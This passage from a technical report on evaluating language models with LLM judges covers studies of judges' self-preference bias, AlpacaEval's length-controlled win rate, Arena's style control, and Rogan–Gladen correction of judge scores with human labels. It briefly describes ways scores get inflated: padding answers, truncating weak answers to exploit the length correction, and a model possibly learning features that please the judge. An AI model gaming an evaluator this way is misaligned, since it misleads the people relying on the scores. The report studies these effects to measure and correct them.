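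Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. This supports the view that strong judges mostly favour themselves because their answers are better. But on mathematics and factual questions, the stronger models were also more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less of this harmful self-preference when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and that models trained to reason at length showed the least.

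### What a confused judge would do anyway

A judge that has failed a problem is likely to be bad at grading answers to it. If it can't distinguish the right solution from the wrong one and picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time and score 50% for harmful self-preference without favouring itself. If it mistakes a faulty method for a sound one, it may score even higher, but it would be just as likely to accept that method from another model.

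Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this, which they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. It has three steps:

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a second model got right. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
2. Find a third model that also got the question wrong. Put its answer in place of the judge's, against the same right answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for it.
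3. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

For one question, the difference is

$$\Delta s = P(\text{vote for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's wrong answer})$$

If several other models failed the question, their probabilities are averaged first. A significance test then checks whether the average difference is above zero by more than chance would explain. In the invented example, the judge voted for 18 of its own 35 inferior answers, or 51%. If it also voted for 16 of 35 inferior answers from other models, only the difference of 2 votes, or about 6 percentage points, is evidence of favouritism.

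Roytburg and colleagues used this control to repeat the experiments of four earlier papers, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows some of the individual results. On open-ended tasks such as news summaries, "wrong" means that other language models rated the answer the worse of the two.

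| Judge | Task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Left after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 33.9% | −5.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

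On MATH500, self-preference fell by an average of 98.76%, but some judges were still biased. The figure is an average of percentage changes, and a judge whose self-preference ends up below zero counts as a fall of more than 100%. Seven of the 11 judges ended up below zero, offsetting Qwen2.5-72B, whose self-preference fell by only 63%, and Qwen2.5-32B, which also kept a significant bias of 12.4 points. The samples were also small because good models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's result is based on 20 wrong answers.

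More of the bias remained on MMLU, where seven of the 11 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers. The seven included all five Qwen models, whose bias grew with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training leads models to favour certain styles of persuasion, but they did not test this.

The results on news summaries are the hardest to reconcile with the 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues. On both collections used in that study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for an inferior summary if it was their own than if another model had written it. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so its preferences could have affected the result, but the 2024 study had no independent measure of quality.

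The control depends on the other model's wrong answer being comparable to the judge's. A judge that arrived at 12 will probably prefer a solution ending in 12 to one ending in 15, even if it cannot tell who wrote either. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only third-party answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. They were also much the same when the researchers left out models from the judge's own family, which the judge might also have favoured.

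Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict was less effective at reducing self-preference under this control than in the original study. Self-preference fell for some judges, but it tended to rise for the Qwen models and in the MMLU results overall. This may be because reasoning helps a judge find the right answer, which lowers its error rate on every model's answers, but doesn't make it more impartial.

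On a leaderboard, a judge that makes errors without favouring any model narrows the measured gaps between all models, as a low Youden's J does, while a judge that favours its own answers moves its own model up the ranking.

### Answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of about equally good answers as test cases, rather than the judge's mistakes, as in the tests described so far. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. This scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human graders. Three experts also grouped 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, and their groupings agreed with this definition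 of equality for 79.8% of the pairs.

Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models. A choice counted only if the judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders. The bias score is the rate of such choices minus a baseline, which is how often the judge picks a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no significant bias.

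Yang and colleagues also checked whether each judge could recognise quality, using pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were in between. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias either, so choosing the strongest model as a judge doesn't protect against self-preference.

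Subtracting the baseline corrects for sensitivity to order, but it can't fully remove preferences for a certain style or length. The paper says that it does. Each answer in a third-party pair takes a turn as the designated one, so a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders scores exactly 50%, whatever its preferences. Verdicts that change with the order lower the score, and all 20 baselines were below 50%. A judge that prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers would therefore still get a positive score after the subtraction, even if authorship played no part.

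Two language models with their own biases assign the scores that define "equal". One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from Google, which also made the two Gemma models in the study. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, some "equal" pairs contain a weaker Gemma answer, and the measured Gemma bias of +0.152 to +0.181 would be an underestimate.

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues told the judge to compare the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across the four models they tried. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The published prompt for the five comparisons allows only a single letter as output, so the judge never writes down its five choices and nobody can check that it made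 them.

### Yes-or-no criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether 12 judges still favour their own answers when they only have to say whether an answer meets a specific criterion. Two of the three datasets have criteria that a program can verify. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, where the judge had to say whether a solution would pass each of 5,685 tests.

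Their measure uses the rate at which the judge passes criteria that an answer actually fails. It divides this rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38.0%, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge in the study, and 97% of its verdicts on this dataset were correct. The other judges' ratios on LiveCodeBench ranged from 0.83 for Qwen3-235B to 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B, an open model also made by OpenAI. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

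GPT-5's ratio may be so high because its mistakes are subtle and those of weaker models are obvious. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B. Most of the effect remained under this control, which is similar to the Evaluator Quality Baseline.

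The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The interval for the ratio of 20 (16.6 to 24.6) treats every test as an independent observation, but the tests belong to only 177 problems. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it may write a faulty program and then misjudge every test of that program for the same reason, so a few misread problems could account for many of its 128 errors. This would still be a serious flaw in a judge that grades its own work, but it wouldn't be a preference for its own writing.

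The third dataset, HealthBench, consists of medical conversations and human-written grading criteria, many of which are subjective. It has no answer key, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges from different model families. Compared with how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points on a 100-point scale, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Both Llama judges scored themselves more harshly than they scored others. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. The reference probably hides some of the bias, because it included a model from the same family as each judge tested. Removing OpenAI's model from the reference raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67.

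On IFEval, self-preference was clearly stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they used criteria. Majority voting among the five judges reduced self-preference on programs. The ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to about 4, and it fell significantly for three of the other four judges on their own programs. On IFEval, voting didn't significantly change any judge's ratio, and giving GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason didn't reduce self-preference.

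### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. The invented table from the start of this section gives a different answer under each measure, if the judge again votes for 16 of 35 inferior answers by other models:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-win rate minus deserved wins | 70/100 − 65/100 | 5 points |
| Gap in agreement with the reference (Wataoka and colleagues) | 52/65 − 17/35 | 0.31 |
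| Harmful self-preference (Chen and colleagues) | 18/35 | 51% |
| Excess over other models' wrong answers (Roytburg and colleagues) | 18/35 − 16/35 | 6 points |
| Ratio of error rates (Pombal and colleagues) | (18/35) ÷ (16/35) | 1.13 |

A ratio can also become very large when the judge rarely makes mistakes about other models. GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench corresponds to a gap of 36 percentage points, which is also large, but its ratio of 1.54 on HealthBench corresponds to a gap of only about 3 points.

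The studies also measure different things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself in the study by Yang and colleagues, yet Pombal and colleagues found it 1.78 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program. Both results can be true, because a model may prefer other models' prose when two answers are equally good and still overlook bugs in code it wrote. A figure for a judge's self-preference is therefore of little use without the task and the type of comparison.

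A high self-win rate doesn't show bias, and a judge's tendency to defend its own errors does so only if it defends other models' errors less. Some judges still favour their own wrong answers after this correction, especially the larger Qwen models on MMLU and GPT-5 on code. But many others show no bias or a bias against their own answers, so there is no general tendency across judges. None of the remedies eliminated self-preference. The benefit of reasoning looked clear in 2025 but has not held up in later tests. The newest judges in these studies are from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

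The cause is still uncertain. Pombal and colleagues retested both 2024 explanations on nine judges with public weights. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't, which fits the recognition hypothesis. The difference was smaller on the other two datasets. Familiarity explained less of the bias in code, where the ratio was still 1.48 among the programs with the lowest perplexity. But a judge may also pass its own faulty program because it repeats the misunderstanding that produced the fault. To separate this from recognition, the code experiments would have needed other models' programs with the same bug, but they matched programs only by the tests they failed.

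## AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate: a published correction for one bias

The remedies described so far change the judge's prompt or collect more verdicts, but a leaderboard can also keep its verdicts and adjust the scores afterwards. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard run by researchers at Stanford University, has done this since March 2024, when a "length-controlled" win rate became its default score. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) described and tested the method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

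AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble requests that people typed into a demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. The judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

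AlpacaEval's developers originally made no adjustment for length because people also seemed to prefer longer answers. According to its documentation, when one answer was clearly longer, human graders preferred it 64% of the time and an early version of the judge preferred it 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human graders on 62.2% of the comparisons, only slightly less often than a single human grader agreed with the majority of the others (65.7%).

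A leaderboard gives developers a reason to exploit a judge's preference for longer answers, and doing so took only a change to the prompt. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise but still give all the necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%. Asking for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored with ordinary answers.

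### The regression and its three terms

The correction tries to answer a hypothetical question: how often would the judge prefer the model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's? Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability, to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

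$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{\text{s.d.}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, positive numbers into more and negative numbers into less. The three terms inside it are:

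- The model term is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation (s.d.) of such differences. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. The coefficient $\phi$ gives the size and direction of the effect.
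- The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ is how strongly a model's results depend on it.

The second step sets the length term to zero, predicts the probability again for every instruction, and averages the results to get the corrected win rate. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and the rates of two models against each other add up to 100%.

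Dubois and colleagues estimate instruction difficulty once, from all models together, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore leaves the older scores unchanged. Separate fitting also means that each model's $\phi$ is estimated by comparing its own answers with one another. $\phi$ is positive if the model wins more often on instructions where its answer is relatively long.

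A developer can exploit the length correction by cutting off the answers on which a model does badly. Short answers then coincide with losses, so the length term absorbs those losses. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, which barely affected ordinary models and cut the corrected rate for the manipulated answers to 12.2%, still more than three times their raw rate.

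### A worked example

Claude 3 Opus's answers were on average about a third shorter than the baseline's. Its raw win rate was 29.0%, and its corrected win rate was 40.4%.

The real calculation averages over 805 instructions, but a single comparison with invented coefficients shows the arithmetic. Suppose that Opus's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, so that the tanh is −0.76. If $\phi$ is 0.67, the length term is 0.67 × (−0.76) = −0.51. If the other two terms add up to −0.39, the total is −0.90, and

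$$\text{logistic}(-0.90) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.90}} \approx 29\%$$

Without the length term, the total is −0.39, and logistic(−0.39) is about 40%.

The adjustment also changed the ranking. Before it, a version of the small open model Mistral fine-tuned by the company Snorkel had a win rate of 34.9% and ranked above Opus. Its answers were almost twice as long as Opus's, and the adjustment lowered its rate to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Most of the large gains went to proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers, and the biggest losses in rank were among open models trained on preference feedback. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

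### Changes of verbosity and agreement with human votes

The table shows win rates for the same models when left alone, asked to be concise, and asked for detail.

| Model | Raw: standard / concise / detailed | Corrected: standard / concise / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 / 22.9 / 64.3 | 50.0 / 41.9 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 / 13.7 / 24.6 | 23.7 / 23.0 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 / 9.4 / 23.2 | 30.2 / 21.6 / 33.8 |
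| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 / 9.2 / 24.4 | 25.3 / 18.2 / 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 / 7.4 / 12.8 | 19.3 / 15.8 / 22.0 |

Dubois and colleagues report that the relative spread of the scores (the standard deviation across the three prompts, divided by a model's typical score) fell from about 25% to 10%. The improvement is obvious for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the weaker models, the relative spread fell mainly because the correction raised their scores. Claude 2.1's range narrowed only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raises its score to the level of the June 2023 GPT-4's ordinary answers, though some of that gain may be deserved if the detailed answers are more useful.

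The second test compares AlpacaEval's ranking with the one that human voters produced on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for this improvement is only suggestive, because its p-value of 0.07 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, found a lower correlation of 0.908 among 20 top models. The two results are compatible, because strong models are closer together and harder to rank. On the same 20 models, MT-Bench scored 0.913 and LMSYS's own test, Arena-Hard-Auto, scored 0.941. A high rank correlation supports only the order of the models, so it doesn't confirm that Opus's win rate should be 40.4% rather than, say, 36%.

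Dubois and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections. The first calculates one win rate for instructions where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and another for those where it was shorter, then averages the two. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Both reduced the relative spread to 15%, and their correlations with Chatbot Arena were 0.95 and 0.96. The second was harder than the regression to exploit by cutting off answers, but its results can't be read as win rates.

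### What the project published

AlpacaEval's website continued to show the raw win rate next to the corrected one, so readers can see that 11.4 points of Opus's 40.4% come from the adjustment. The project also published the formula, the code, a notebook of the alternatives it had considered, and every answer with the judge's verdict on it.

A critic who thinks that tanh is the wrong curve, or that the penalty on $\phi$ is too weak, can therefore refit the regression to the same verdicts, without paying for new ones, and show which models change position. If the project had published only corrected scores, a critic would first have to reproduce the judging. Even with everything published, a critic can check only the adjustment, not the verdicts themselves.

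Researchers still report both raw and length-controlled scores. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, does so for AlpacaEval. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does so for a newer version of Arena-Hard, which has a built-in length adjustment. On hard prompts, the adjustment lowers the score of the paper's own training method from 20.4 to 17.3, even though the answers and the judge's verdicts stay the same.

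### When length is part of quality

The main objection is that longer answers are often better because they contain more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that length affects the verdict mostly through the amount of information in an answer. In one of its experiments, GPT-4's answers pasted three times in a row lost to the originals more often than they won, so the judge evidently wasn't responding to length alone.

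Hu and colleagues also had people compare answers GPT-4 wrote under three prompts with the baseline's answers. The third prompt, "Quality Enhancement", asks for detail, relevance and logic. In a second comparison, they replaced each baseline answer with another about as long as the GPT-4 answer being tested. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Prompt | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected | People, usual baseline | People, baseline of similar length |
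|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 58.9 |

Against the usual baseline, the raw win rate is closer to people's choices under all three prompts than the corrected rate, which is off by 24, 7 and 17 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable.

However, the corrected rate is meant to predict the win rate at equal length, so the last column is the fairer comparison. The corrected rate is closer to that column than the raw rate in all three rows, off by about 6, 2 and 10 points compared with 14, 10 and 11. The match isn't exact, since GPT-4 wrote the new baseline answers to a set length and their content changed too.

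The result for the Quality Enhancement prompt still supports the objection. When lengths were similar, people preferred these answers to the baseline's in 58.9% of comparisons, but the corrected rate of 49.4% makes them look no better than average. If the prompt led the model to write longer answers where it had more to say, the regression would have counted part of that improvement as an effect of length.

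The better score depends on how it will be used. Someone choosing between finished answers may want the longer one, and the raw rate reflects that. Dubois and colleagues want a score that changes little with the prompt, because users "usually think of evaluations of models rather than the entire system". They acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers were equally long is a simplifying assumption.

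Better data may not settle how much of the effect of length is bias. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human graders compared pairs of outputs in which the one designed to be better was almost always longer. In a matched set of comparisons, they chose the output designed to be better 70.3% of the time. After the researchers regenerated the outputs to reverse the difference in length, that share fell to 43.7%. The average of the two is 57.0%, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over 50% was associated with length. That fraction doesn't measure bias, because, as the researchers point out, the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis, and regenerating the outputs may have changed their quality.

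### One curve for every instruction

The regression gives each model a single $\phi$ for all 805 instructions. A question about the capital of Peru needs a much shorter answer than a request for a travel plan, yet the formula applies the same effect to both verdicts for the same difference in length. If extra length helps the travel plan and hurts the answer about Peru, the correction removes an average of the two effects and is wrong for both.

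Because the regression estimates $\phi$ from the verdicts, it can handle judges with opposite length preferences, like those in Soumik's trial. But an estimate from one judge or set of tasks may not apply to another. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, with fairly simple English instructions and one judging prompt. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) examined the related question of how output length affects the accuracy of four newer judges. Accuracy generally fell as length increased on three of six datasets, but no pattern held across all six.

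The correction does not remove other biases. If the judge favours a model's tone, or favours models from its own developer, the model term $\theta_m$ absorbs the advantage and the corrected win rate includes it. AlpacaEval's judge is also its baseline, so self-preference would lower every other model's score. As a check, Dubois and colleagues compared five models using three judges from different developers. All three judges gave the same ranking, but their scores differed considerably. Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% when it judged itself.

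### Style control on human votes

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena, applied the same idea to its own rankings in August 2024. This was a correction of the human votes that had served as the yardstick for AlpacaEval. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method. The standard ranking gives each model a strength $\beta$, and the difference between two strengths predicts which model will win a vote. Style control adds the differences in style:

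$$P(\text{left answer wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}} + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The four style features $z_k$ compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then rescaled. Before rescaling, the length feature is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (word fragments) but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Unlike AlpacaEval's $\phi$, each coefficient $\gamma_k$ is the same for all models.

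Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. The 0.98 correlation therefore measures agreement with voters who also responded to length. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The coefficients also depend on which features the regression includes. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. An unmeasured feature can distort the other coefficients in the same way, or its effect can remain in the models' estimated strengths. LMSYS published the votes and code. It also warned that length may correlate with real quality, for instance when an answer explains its reasoning.

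Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answers, which Gemini 2.0 Flash sorts into five categories from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones in 54% of votes, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. In those conversations a harsh tone is part of doing the task well, so controlling for it removes credit that the answer earned.

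Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two further changes. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. Arena had also turned some ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons, and in May 2026 it began correcting for two biases in those votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Each correction required someone to notice and name the bias, whereas multicalibration, as *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it, can also reduce some biases that nobody has named. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, with and without style control, for text, vision, search and documents.

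### The leaderboard since 2024

AlpacaEval's leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, so it contains none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The software still receives minor maintenance, including an option added in August 2025 to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but scores from a different judge aren't comparable with the published ones.

Researchers later obtained high corrected scores with worthless answers. The ordinary entries at the top of the leaderboard also suggest that controlling for length wasn't enough. In the final update, a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, had a corrected win rate of 76.7%. GPT-4o had led a July 2024 snapshot with 57.5%. Klu warns against comparing snapshots directly, but the gap is large. Length seems to explain little of it, since the Gemma model's raw win rate was 77.8%, almost the same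 as its corrected rate. Its developers may have made it better at these simple instructions, or it may have learned to produce something else that raises its score with the judge.

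## Correcting a score with a sample of human labels

AlpacaEval's regression corrects only for length. With a sample of human labels, researchers can correct for all the judge's mistakes together, without knowing what caused them. People grade some of the answers that the judge has graded, and researchers count the judge's mistakes in that sample and adjust the overall score to account for them.

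### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The method comes from medicine. A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive isn't the share who are sick. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language model judges.

Let θ be the true share of good answers, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge's passes come from two groups. Good answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge passes $q_1$ of them. Bad answers make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly passes 1 − $q_0$ of those. The judge's pass rate $p$ is the sum:

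$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Collecting the terms in θ gives $p = \theta(q_0 + q_1 - 1) + (1 - q_0)$. The bracket is Youden's J, so this is the formula for the expected raw score from the start of the report. Solving it for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 60% of a model's answers. The corrected score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. Adding 0.7 and subtracting 1 removes the 30 percentage points that this judge would award even if every answer were bad. Dividing by 0.6 restores real differences in quality to their full size, because the judge's errors shrink them.

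The same idea works for scales with more than two grades. Instead of two error rates, the correction uses a table showing how often the judge gives each possible grade to answers that deserve a particular grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers graded on a six-grade scale by a judge that avoided extreme grades. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265. But a six-grade table contains 30 independent error rates, and each one has to be estimated from labelled examples.

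### The cost in precision

An evaluator doesn't know the judge's error rates and has to estimate them from a calibration set. That adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Lee and colleagues derive its approximate variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items, $m_0$ the number of bad answers in the calibration set and $m_1$ the number of good ones. With 1,000 test items and 100 calibration items of each kind, the three terms in the example are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. They add up to 0.00099, and dividing by J² = 0.36 gives 0.00275. The square root is 0.052, so the 95% interval is about 50% ± 10 points.

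The raw score's interval is only ±3 points (57% to 63%), and the true rate of 50% is far outside it. The corrected interval is wider, mostly because the calibration set contributes three quarters of its variance. Grading a million test items instead of 1,000 would narrow the corrected interval only to about ±9 points.

The simple formula is unreliable when the calibration set is small. If a judge passes all ten good answers in the set, its estimated sensitivity is 1, and the formula treats that estimate as certain. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend therefore adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate, which turns 10/10 into 11/12. It also adjusts the raw score in a similar way, shifts the centre slightly, and cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. In the example, with its 200 labels, these adjustments make little difference,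 and the interval runs from 39.4% to 60.3%.

Human labels are the expensive part, so Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide them. An evaluator first labels a small pilot set, for instance ten good and ten bad answers, to get rough error rates. The rest of the budget then follows the rule

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

For the example judge and a raw score of 60%, the rule gives 107 bad answers and 93 good ones, which is so close to an even split that it gains almost nothing. For a weak model with a raw score of 36%, which corrects to 10%, it gives 151 and 49, and the margin falls from about ±14 points to ±12. Nearly all of that model's answers are bad, so the judge's treatment of bad answers matters most. Using the rule requires finding enough answers of each kind. If only one answer in ten is bad, collecting 100 bad ones means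 labelling about 1,000.

In simulations with the example's error rates, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but intervals around the raw score almost never did. Lee and colleagues also estimated the win rates of six older models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. These intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 points wide.

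Using human labels alone can be more precise than correcting a judge's score. In the example, 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers would give the model a margin of about ±7 points, compared with ±10 after correction. Lee and colleagues calculate when correction is more precise, assuming unlimited test items. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, and even then correction is more precise only for models of middling quality. At 90%, it is more precise for true rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

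### Impossible scores and disputed labels

The estimator returns a value between 0 and 1 only if the raw score is between 1 − $q_0$ and $q_1$. When the error rates are poorly estimated, the raw score often falls outside that range. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the titles that models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

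*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to 35 accuracy figures for judges. Of the corrected figures, 30 were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%. This is probably a misuse of the formula more than a flaw in it. The formula is meant for a pass rate, but the paper used the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right 80% of the time, both on items that should pass and on items that should fail, would get a corrected score of (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or 100%.

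Correction cannot recover defects that the judge never detects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checked the conversations of an automated transaction agent for defects. In one batch it flagged none, although people confirmed 23. When nothing is flagged, the estimator returns zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. When such a judge does flag some conversations, the correction is large. If it catches a fifth of all defects, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of the conversations, the correction raises the estimated defect rate from 10% to 50%. The paper treats the 50% figure only as an order of magnitude.

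A corrected score also reflects the opinions of whoever supplied the labels. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and the model classified 23.3% of them as educational. The Rogan–Gladen correction lowered this to 19.5% with the study's agreed labels and to 12.7% with the first annotator's labels alone, but raised it to 24.0% with the second's. The judge can also influence the labels. In the study of recommended titles, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this draws people towards the verdict and makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

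### Prediction-powered inference

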